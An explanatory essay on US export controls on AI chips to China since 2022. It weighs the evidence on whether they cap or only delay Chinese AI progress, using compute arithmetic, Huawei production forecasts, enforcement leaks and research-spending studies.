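# Why Compute and Chip Restrictions May Fail to Cap a Rival's AI Progress

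## What is restricted and what the restrictions are expected to do

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale to China of the most capable AI chips, and of the memory and machines needed to make them. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed items to certain buyers or countries, or require a licence for it. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, which are processors built for artificial-intelligence work, such as the H100. Huawei's Ascend line is China's main alternative. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build much of the world's chipmaking machinery, have tightened their own rules alongside the United States.

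Chip restrictions are meant to limit a country's AI by limiting its computing power, or compute. Advanced AI models take an enormous amount of compute to train and run, and compute comes from chips, so a country that cannot buy the chips should end up with weaker AI, or less of it. Analysts disagree about whether this will happen to China. Some expect it to run short of compute and fall steadily behind. Others expect smuggling, Chinese-made chips and better algorithms to defeat the controls. A third group expects China to reach each stage of AI progress late, but without ever hitting a limit.

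Descriptions of the policy are consistent with more than one of these expectations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the aims as keeping the American lead in chips and AI and "slowing" China's development of competitive capabilities. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain the compute they need to develop and deploy frontier models. Slowing means delay, but withholding the compute that a frontier model needs is closer to a cap, which is a level of ability or scale that a rival cannot pass while the restrictions last.

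Nearly all the evidence on whether the controls work concerns China. They also cover Russia, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes, but none of these has an AI industry large enough to show much effect. Any general claim about restricting "a rival" therefore rests on evidence from one very large country over about four years.

### Compute and the chips that supply it

A language model is, in the computer, a long list of numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, over and over. Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a training run at

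6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens).

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real run might get 40 per cent of that. At this rate, ten thousand H100s would finish training in about 17 days, and one thousand would need nearly six months.

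Running the model takes less compute per token than training it, at roughly 2 FLOP for each parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP in this example. But every token for every user adds to the total, and after 30 trillion tokens the developer has used as much compute to run the model as to train it. Developers also need compute for experiments and for a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks by writing out long answers. Because that stage is much like ordinary use, a shortage of chips suited to running models can also slow training.

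An AI chip combines several parts that are hard to make. The logic die, the piece of silicon at the centre, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's parameters and feed them to the die. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory on a common base, with connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Lithography machines, which are further back in the supply chain, print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also print quite fine patterns if the chipmaker exposes the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

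A country needs all of these at once, and observers disagree about which one is best to withhold. FDD Action, an advocacy group, argues in its briefing *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that memory, packaging and logic will decide whether China closes the gap, and that logic is the only one of the three on which Congress can still act decisively. The Congressional Research Service, however, notes that some experts see HBM as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend chips.

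To add up different chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. The H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, peaks at about 148 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, compared with about 989 trillion for the H100. The ratio is about 0.15, so 100,000 H20s count as about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent is a handy but rather crude unit, since it leaves out memory, networking and software. The H20 has more memory than the original H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster. Nvidia's H800, another model for China, counts as a full H100-equivalent even though Nvidia slowed its links to other chips, which matters when thousands of them work on one training run. A Huawei chip with a respectable peak speed may still do less useful work if developers' existing programs run badly on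 it.

### The rules since 2022

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's leading chips, so a ban on shipments from American ports would achieve little. Washington relies instead on the foreign direct product rule, which extends its licensing power to goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. Some controls apply to named companies on the Entity List, a register of firms that need special permission to receive American goods. Others apply to a whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system, and its main steps against China's AI compute are these:

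- **October 2022.** BIS restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia loses the right to sell its A100 and H100 to China without a licence, and answers with the A800 and H800, whose slower chip-to-chip links keep them just within the limits.
- **October 2023.** BIS rewrites the test around a chip's total arithmetic performance and its performance per area of silicon, which catches the A800 and H800. Nvidia brings out the H20.
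- **December 2024.** Controls on HBM and on equipment for advanced packaging now cover all of China. Memory already mounted on a permitted chip, such as the H20, stays legal to sell.
- **April 2025.** Washington requires a licence for the H20. It reverses course that summer, and in August approves sales of the H20 and of AMD's MI308 in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- **December 2025.** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, a faster-memory version of the H100, for a 25 per cent cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) traces how a rule of January 2026 then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.
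- **November 2026.** BIS extends licensing to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, a practice known as remote access. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping buyers from getting round the existing limits on shipments. The threshold works out at roughly 760 H100s.

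The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in the November 2026 measure.

Three more bills were close to passing on 5 December 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would, among other things, ban exports of all ASML's DUV immersion lithography tools to China.

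In July, lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the annual defence bill, and China objected (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A scandal over alleged diversion, in which lawfully sold chips are passed on to forbidden buyers, then increased support for the measures. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted the Speaker of the House in mid-November on a growing consensus for limits. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drew partly on Bloomberg in reporting that this was the last approval needed to include them in the package. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought all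 three were likely to pass by the end of the year (McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

The controls have expanded to cover machines, memory and rented computing, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in 2026 the administration also restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. But the controls have not tightened steadily. In 2023 Nvidia could lawfully sell China the H800, a chip equivalent to one H100. After October of that year, the fastest data-centre chip it could sell there was equivalent to 0.15 of an H100, and in April 2025 that chip needed a licence too. Since January 2026, Chinese buyers have again been able to buy a chip equivalent to a full H100, with licences granted case by case. Chinese progress in 2023 and in 2026 therefore took place under quite different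 restrictions.

### Four things a cap can mean

People who argue over whether controls "cap" Chinese AI often have different quantities in mind.

The most literal is the number of chips that Chinese organisations hold, which analysts usually express in H100-equivalents. Export controls act on this number directly. Even here a ceiling is harder to impose than it sounds, because chips keep working for years after delivery. If a country gained 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, and each lasted five years, its stock would go on rising until it reached a million. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

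The best model anyone in the country can train depends on how many chips one developer can gather for one run, how long the developer is willing to wait, and how good the methods are. A country with a modest stock of chips could still train a very strong model by giving most of them to a single laboratory.

How widely a country can run its models depends much more on its total stock of chips, and on memory. A government that wants AI in every office and factory needs chips to run it long after training has finished. FDD Action puts Chinese models' share of the world's AI token use at about 1 per cent in 2025 and 30 per cent in 2026. This rise is good evidence that people want Chinese models, but weak evidence about how much compute China has, because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a company in Europe can run one on American chips.

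Officials most often cite military use as the reason for the restrictions, and it is probably the hardest use to cap by limiting the total supply of chips. A model that sorts satellite pictures may need only a few servers, too few to show up in any national total. Controls on military use therefore depend on keeping goods from particular users, which is also difficult. The Congressional Research Service reports that Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, which the US government had put on the Entity List in 2015.

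The H20 shows how one control can work against one of these targets and miss another. The October 2023 rule restricted chips by their arithmetic speed, and it cut that speed in Nvidia's chips for China by about 85 per cent, a severe loss for a developer planning a big training run. But the speed of generating text often depends on memory speed, because the chip must read through the model's parameters for each new token. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can go through a 70-gigabyte model some 48 times a second. An H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second and can go through the same model some 57 times, so it generates text slightly faster for a single user. This advantage shrinks or disappears when a chip serves many users at once or processes long documents, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. The rule seriously hampered training, but it left Chinese companies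 free to buy a good chip for running models until the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

CSIS, a research institute in Washington, reports a similar split in a broader assessment, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. It finds that the controls disrupted China's access to leading chips and equipment, but that progress towards constraining its AI "has been limited". Both findings can be true because access to hardware and progress in AI are different things.

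### A ceiling or a lag

Restrictions can limit each of the four quantities in two ways. They can impose an absolute ceiling, which is a level the restricted country does not pass while the restrictions last. They can also impose a lag, in which the restricted country eventually reaches every level, but later than a leader that keeps advancing. The training example above is purely a lag, because a country with a tenth of the chips can train the same model but takes ten times as long.

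Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold each year. A rival with a sixteenth as much compute, also growing fourfold each year, stays two years behind even though the absolute gap widens. Now suppose the two start level and the rival's compute only doubles each year. After four years, the leader has 256 times the original amount and the rival has 16 times, a level the leader reached two years earlier. The delay grows by six months every year, but the rival's compute still has no ceiling. It would reach one only if new chips did no more than replace worn-out ones. Even then, the rival's AI could keep improving, because better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips train better models over time.

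Whether it matters more to delay a rival or to cap its progress depends on what the restrictions are for, so the same policy can do well by one standard and badly by another. If the aim is to stay ahead in a contest decided by relative strength, a lag of a year or two may be worth a great deal, especially if the leader can use the time to build a further advantage. If the worry is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon, the restrictions have to keep the rival below that level, because a lag only postpones the danger.

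The two are also hard to tell apart from a few years of data. A Chinese model that matches last year's best American model shows that there was no ceiling at that level, but there could still be one at a higher level, where training runs are larger and a chip shortage would hurt more.

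## The case that restrictions will hold a rival down

People who expect the controls to hold China down rely mainly on a calculation about chip supply. They accept that Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones so far. But they argue that the best models need more compute every year, and that a country without the best chip factories will supply a shrinking share of it.

### Why the gap should widen

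The argument starts from the price of improvement. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gave an illustration: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Each equal step up takes ten times the money, and so roughly ten times the compute. (Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls.)

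Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that compute for frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. A country whose supply of chips grows more slowly than that falls further behind every year.

Developers need compute for more than training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, and argues that an advantage in chips compounds because more chips make better products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds a second feedback loop. Developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the side with more chips should also find more of the improvements. This loop should strengthen as models take over more of the research.

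Chips are also the one ingredient that the United States can withhold. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. But three American companies designed the chips behind 96 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025 (Nvidia 67 per cent, Google 18 and Amazon 11), according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by the American Action Forum. The factories that make such chips depend on machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. David Feith (2026), a former White House official, told the Senate that these machines may matter even more than the chips, because finished chips give China compute now, but the machines would let it make chips in the future.

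Huawei's history is the best evidence that manufacturing, rather than design, holds China back. In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire said that in 2019 Huawei had designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and by McGuire's account Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, when it released one that was less competitive than its 2019 chip had been. TSMC also made nearly three million dies for Huawei's later chips, in breach of the controls, which complicates the example a little. Still, a company that has to get its chips made abroad in secret probably cannot make enough of them at home.

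### McGuire's forecast for Huawei

McGuire published the fullest version of the argument in December 2025, just after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Supporters of the decision had argued that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, in which case withholding Nvidia's chips would achieve little. McGuire tested this claim by multiplying the quality of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make.

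McGuire compared chip quality using the roadmaps that Nvidia published in March 2025 and Huawei published that September. He used total processing performance, a score in American export rules that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's best chip scored about five times as high as Huawei's in late 2025, and the ratio would rise to seventeen by the second half of 2027.

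Huawei's own plans account for part of the change. The two Ascend 950 models due in 2026 score lower than the Ascend 910C, which was already on sale, and Huawei did not plan to beat the H200 until the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027. McGuire saw the drop as a possible sign that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was struggling to make powerful chips. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire had also offered a more innocent explanation, that the 910C joins two processors in one package and the 950 may use only one.

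Huawei's chip output was harder to estimate, with estimates for 2025 ranging from 200,000 chips, the Commerce Department's figure, to 400,000. McGuire based a median case on 400,000 chips and an aggressive case on 800,000.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
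| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, median case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

McGuire gives no median share for 2026, so the figure here is half the aggressive share. Huawei makes only 910Cs in 2025, an even mix of 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027. Nvidia's output grows by half each year, and each new Nvidia chip makes up 20 per cent of production in its first year and 80 per cent in its second.

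In the table's aggressive case, Huawei goes from making 18 per cent as many chips as Nvidia to making 40 per cent as many. Its share of compute still falls, because the average Nvidia chip improves so much while the average Huawei chip gets slightly worse. The widening gap in the forecast therefore comes mostly from chip quality, and the forecast depends on both companies keeping to their roadmaps.

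McGuire claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's compute. This follows from the table if the increase is measured from 2025. A hundred times 800,000 is 80 million chips, which is twenty times the 4 million that would give Huawei 2 per cent, so Huawei would reach about 40 per cent. Starting from the median case, it would reach about 20 per cent. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire estimated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. On generous assumptions about how many usable chips each silicon wafer yields, that would take 11 million wafers a year, compared with about 17 million for TSMC's entire output.

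Huawei has already done better than McGuire's median case. FDD Action put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, which matches McGuire's aggressive case and is twice the highest public estimate McGuire had found. The median case was far too low on quantity, but this changes the conclusion little, since the aggressive case gives Huawei only 5 per cent of Nvidia's compute.

The quality figures deserve more suspicion. Chips work faster but less accurately when they use fewer bits for each number, and Nvidia's newest chips can go down to 4 bits where Huawei's 910C stops at 8. McGuire suggests that counting the benefit of these shorter formats would widen the gap, but the fivefold ratio seems to include some of it already. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives specifications on which Nvidia's B300 scores about five times as high as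 a 910C if 4-bit arithmetic counts, and about 3.3 times as high if both chips use 8 bits. No flagship model was then known to have used 4-bit training. The official figures also overstate the 910C's performance, which partly offsets this error. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C delivered only about 60 per cent of an H100's performance in practice, though its official score is closer to 80 per cent.

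McGuire's figures of 4 and 2 per cent compare the production of two companies, one of which sells to the whole world. China's total compute also includes Nvidia chips it bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese makers. The figures are evidence, as Anthropic says, that the compute gap appears to be widening, but they do not mean that China will have 2 per cent of America's compute.

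### How much is at stake in a change of policy

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. The range depends on how far developers use 4-bit arithmetic. The institute's earlier report, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), had led to a single estimate of 31 times.

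If the United States allowed unlimited H200 sales, the advantage would shrink to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. McGuire similarly concluded that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Supporters of the controls make a strong argument that the controls do a great deal to preserve the gap, since allowing sales of one older chip could close so much of it.

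These estimates also show that China does not need Nvidia's newest chips to catch up. The Institute for Progress calculated that a training cluster built from H200s could match one built from B300s at about 50 per cent higher cost, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. On this view, the total compute that reaches China matters more than whether it includes the best chips.

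But the figure of 21 to 49 times applies only if enforcement is perfect, and it covers only one year's new chips. A footnote adds the condition that the United States and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on chipmaking machines.

### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

The most common objection is that controls backfire by pushing China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. An essay from the Asia Society replies that this exaggerates both the speed and the quality of Chinese substitution, the replacement of restricted chips with home-made ones. China has sought self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014, years before the chip controls, and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The results are expensive. SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process reportedly costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many good chips.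 (McGuire had described SMIC as stuck one generation further back, at 7 nanometres, so supporters of the controls do not quite agree on how far it has got.)

Feith adds that China came to dominate high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls to provoke it. If Beijing pursues self-reliance either way, selling it chips only gives it more compute in the meantime.

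This is persuasive about Beijing's motives but less so about Chinese companies. The Asia Society essay itself argues that controls forced firms to adopt inferior Chinese alternatives, and those firms are now customers whose money and engineers can help improve Huawei's products. The Institute for Progress has a better answer, which is that Beijing already made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips even though it owned Nvidia ones, and a training run failed as a result. If the government will insist on Chinese chips even when better ones are available, lifting the controls would take few customers away from Huawei.

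Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage. Matt Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress what several of them had said at a meeting at Tsinghua University that January. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap with the United States might even be widening, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent named production capacity as the main bottleneck. Executives who want more chips have a reason to say such things, but their companies also act as if they were short of chips. The Asia Society essay reports that Zhipu capped daily new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of their earlier number after demand overwhelmed its servers. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that in late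 November 2026 Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

### DeepSeek and the efficiency objection

DeepSeek was the hardest early test of this view. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to leading American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek said training it cost about $6 million. Many people concluded that clever engineering had made chip controls pointless. Amodei's essay, written a few weeks later, became the standard reply.

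Amodei first argued that V3's cost was roughly what people should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out about a year after American developers trained similar models, so it should have cost about a quarter as much. It was also somewhat worse, which Amodei thought accounted for another factor of two, so an eightfold lower cost would have been normal. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on its own comparable model, and an eighth of that is close to DeepSeek's figure.

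The next step in the argument was that companies spend such savings on better models, because a more capable model is worth so much. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, a company with a billion dollars still spends the billion and gets a model that would previously have cost two billion. American companies would soon use DeepSeek's improvements in the same way, on many more chips.

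Amodei also argued that DeepSeek had not really been short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. This was perhaps a half or a third of what a major American AI company had. He thought the controls would matter at a larger scale, because he expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips, but could hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth. If China could not get the millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might use the time to build a lasting lead.

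The reply is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had made compute unimportant. But it is also a large concession, because it implies that two years of controls had left a leading Chinese laboratory with enough chips to keep pace. Anyone who accepted it had to wait for larger training runs to see whether the controls worked.

### Leaks as a reason to tighten

The most thorough accounts of the controls' failures often come from their supporters. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) lists several failures besides the early rules that let the A800 and H800 through. Chinese companies stockpiled years' worth of high-bandwidth memory after news of coming restrictions leaked. Firms on the Entity List built physical bridges to neighbouring factories that were not on it, to use the machines inside. Feith adds remote access, continued sales of chipmaking machines, and smuggling,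 which may account for a third of China's compute. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

None of them concludes that the policy is hopeless. The Asia Society essay describes the problem as a fence that is "too short" and calls for location checks on exported chips. Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a 12-to-24-month lead in frontier capabilities. By September 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) was reporting that Amodei wanted Washington to bar all sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. McGuire welcomed the November 2026 rule, which also requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia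 and Brazil.

Some of the failures look easy to fix. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it apparently also dropped, by accident, an older ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Feith, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could then buy servers full of Blackwell chips until the Commerce Department clarified the rules a year later. This was a drafting mistake that officials later corrected, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of why embargoes fail.

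But this reply can be made to fit any outcome, since supporters can say the controls are working if China falls behind and were too loose if it keeps up. Feith even counts smuggling as a sign that the policy is "biting". Smuggling does show that Chinese buyers want the chips badly, but every chip that arrives also eases the shortage. A forecast of what controls will achieve should assume the enforcement a government is likely to manage, given lobbying, trade talks and drafting mistakes, rather than the enforcement its advisers recommend.

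*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that if Washington strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. By this estimate enforcement matters a great deal, though China would still have a substantial amount of compute.

### What the case depends on

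Four premises carry the argument, and evidence can count against each of them.

Restrictions can work only if leaks are small relative to China's own chip production. If Huawei makes 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, diverting 4 per cent of Nvidia's output to China would match everything Huawei makes. The weaker China's chip industry is, the more a modest leak matters. Amodei's confidence that a million chips would be hard to smuggle already looks doubtful, since the upper end of an estimate that Feith cites is well above a million H100-equivalents.

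Restrictions will hold China down only if it remains slow to replace restricted chips with its own. Rhodium projects that, under strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 would be 17 to 1 if China's chip production grows weakly, but 5 to 1 if it grows well. In the second case, the gap narrows after 2027 even though Washington does everything that supporters of the controls ask.

The case for restrictions depends on efficiency gains helping the leader at least as much as the follower. If both sides learn to train models with a quarter of the compute, the leader keeps the same proportional advantage. That advantage shrinks if Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation faster than American developers learn from Chinese ones. Even an equal gain brings the follower closer to any fixed level of dangerous ability.

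Finally, the case depends on compute determining capability, and supporters of the controls disagree about which capability matters most. RAND expected China to match American models during 2025 but did not think this would discredit the policy, because China would still lack the compute to run AI throughout its economy. Anthropic considers the intelligence of the best models the most important front in the competition. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argues that the key question is whether China can concentrate enough of its chips in one leading developer. If it can, the national gap in chips could widen for years while the best Chinese model stayed close to the best American one, an outcome that RAND could still call a success but Anthropic could not.

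## The case that restrictions will fail, and the case that they only delay

Two groups reject the forecast that China will fall steadily behind. One thinks the controls backfire because they give Chinese chipmakers a market, reduce American chipmakers' revenue and push Chinese laboratories to manage with less compute. The other expects the controls to delay China's progress without capping it.

### A protected market for Huawei

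A Chinese company planning a data centre wants chips it can still buy and program in five years. Before the controls, this usually meant Nvidia chips, and Chinese developers wrote their software for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. Once Washington could cut off the supply at any time, a slower Huawei chip became the safer choice. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) describes how Huawei then gains without having to compete with Nvidia. Each customer who switches helps pay for Huawei's research, and each engineer who learns to program its chips makes them more useful to the next customer.

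Events since 2025 fit this account fairly well. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that American officials then approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but that Nvidia had sold none in China by mid-May 2026. The main reason it gives is that Beijing no longer regards American chip companies as reliable suppliers. A developer who built models around the H200 could lose access to it if the rules changed again, as happened with the H20. Brookings concludes that American companies have lost China's AI chip market and have no prospect of regaining it.

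Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made similar arguments for years. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). By the following summer he was calling Nvidia's Chinese competitors "giants", the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In December 2026 he was still arguing that licensed sales preserve American influence and that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

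Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake in this advocacy, as The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) points out. Castro works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose supporters include corporations, and Brookings discloses unrestricted donations from Google, which designs its own AI chips. The other side has commercial interests too. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that leading American AI laboratories favour tighter controls because they want protection from competition. An interested party can still be right, but these interests are good reasons to look for evidence from other sources.

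The British institute Chatham House gives reasons for failure that do not depend on Huawei. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling grows with demand, that developers can get more out of each chip by improving their methods, and that a country may gain more by spreading adequate models quickly than by training the best one. It recommends keeping some controls and adding others, such as limits on who can query a powerful model and checks on customers who use one through the cloud.

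These arguments for failure don't fit together very well. If smuggled and rented Nvidia chips are plentiful, Huawei's home market is not well protected from them, and Chinese companies have little reason to smuggle those chips if Huawei's are good enough. Chatham House describes a growing illicit trade, but Brookings thinks the evasion is too small to show real dependence on American chips. That view is hard to reconcile with Feith's estimate that smuggling may account for a third of China's compute.

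### Lost sales and American research

Chip companies pay for research out of their revenue. If a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on research, losing a tenth of its sales cuts its research budget by a tenth. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models such losses for American semiconductor firms in four scenarios, the most severe being a complete ban on sales to China. The actual loss depends on whether companies protect their research budgets when sales fall, and on whether other customers buy the chips that would have gone to China.

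CEPA, a think tank, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that export controls cut the market value of American firms by $130 billion and reduced bank lending to them, their profitability and their employment. But a fall in market value reflects investors' expectations, and the company may still spend as much on research.

Andreas Schumacher measured research more directly in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* The sample was the 30 American and allied companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2024. Schumacher read transcripts of their investor calls and sorted the companies into those affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls, and the rest. Two companies were in both affected groups. For each set of restrictions, Schumacher compared research spending and patent filings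 in the two years before and the two years after. Every company counted equally, so that the largest would not dominate the average.

| | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 measure | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 measure | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

Patent offices publish applications after an 18-month delay, so there were no usable patent figures for the 2022 controls. Schumacher found no manager who reported that the 2019 restrictions had reduced innovation, and managers were just as confident about their research after 2022.

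The AI boom probably contributed more than the controls to the large difference after 2022, and Schumacher offers it as one explanation. The controls covered AI chips and the machines for making them, so the affected companies were selling into the fastest-growing part of the industry. Using the index as it stood in September 2024 also favours companies that had done well by then.

Many of the affected companies had also kept much of their Chinese business. Nvidia was still selling weakened chips there. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that the three largest American makers of chipmaking machines increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. The most likely reason is that Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of rules.

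Schumacher's results are decent evidence that research at the main hardware companies did not collapse in the first two years of the controls. They cannot show how much those companies would have spent with full access to China, or what happened after Nvidia's share of that market fell to zero. They are also very little evidence about AI progress, because the sample contains no Chinese companies and a larger research budget does not show whether a company's next chip will be better, let alone whether anyone will train a better model on it.

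### The turn to open models

The controls may be part of the reason Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that cannot count on foreign chips or AI services has more use for a model it can adapt to whatever hardware it has. Castro thinks the United States is losing influence as a result, and notes that in the year after DeepSeek released its R1 model, new Chinese models were downloaded more than those of any other country.

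Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for this response on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted weekly "forks", copies of a project that developers make for their own use, around the US CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the US export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the series they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American series. Chinese research on using less compute, for example by compressing models, also grew relative to American research after the 2022 controls.

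These numbers are weaker evidence of a Chinese response than they appear. Jin and colleagues could not see where developers were, so they assigned every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. If the times are in universal time, as GitHub's public records are, the Chinese series includes the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The series also covers three quarters of the day, so it probably starts from a higher number of forks, and equal percentage growth would then look like a bigger rise.

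The choice of events is also a problem. The CHIPS Act is mainly a subsidy law. DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rule, and that release would have sent developers to GitHub even without the rule. The comparison of research papers uses the number of papers on each topic rather than each topic's share of a country's output, so it partly reflects the general growth of Chinese AI research.

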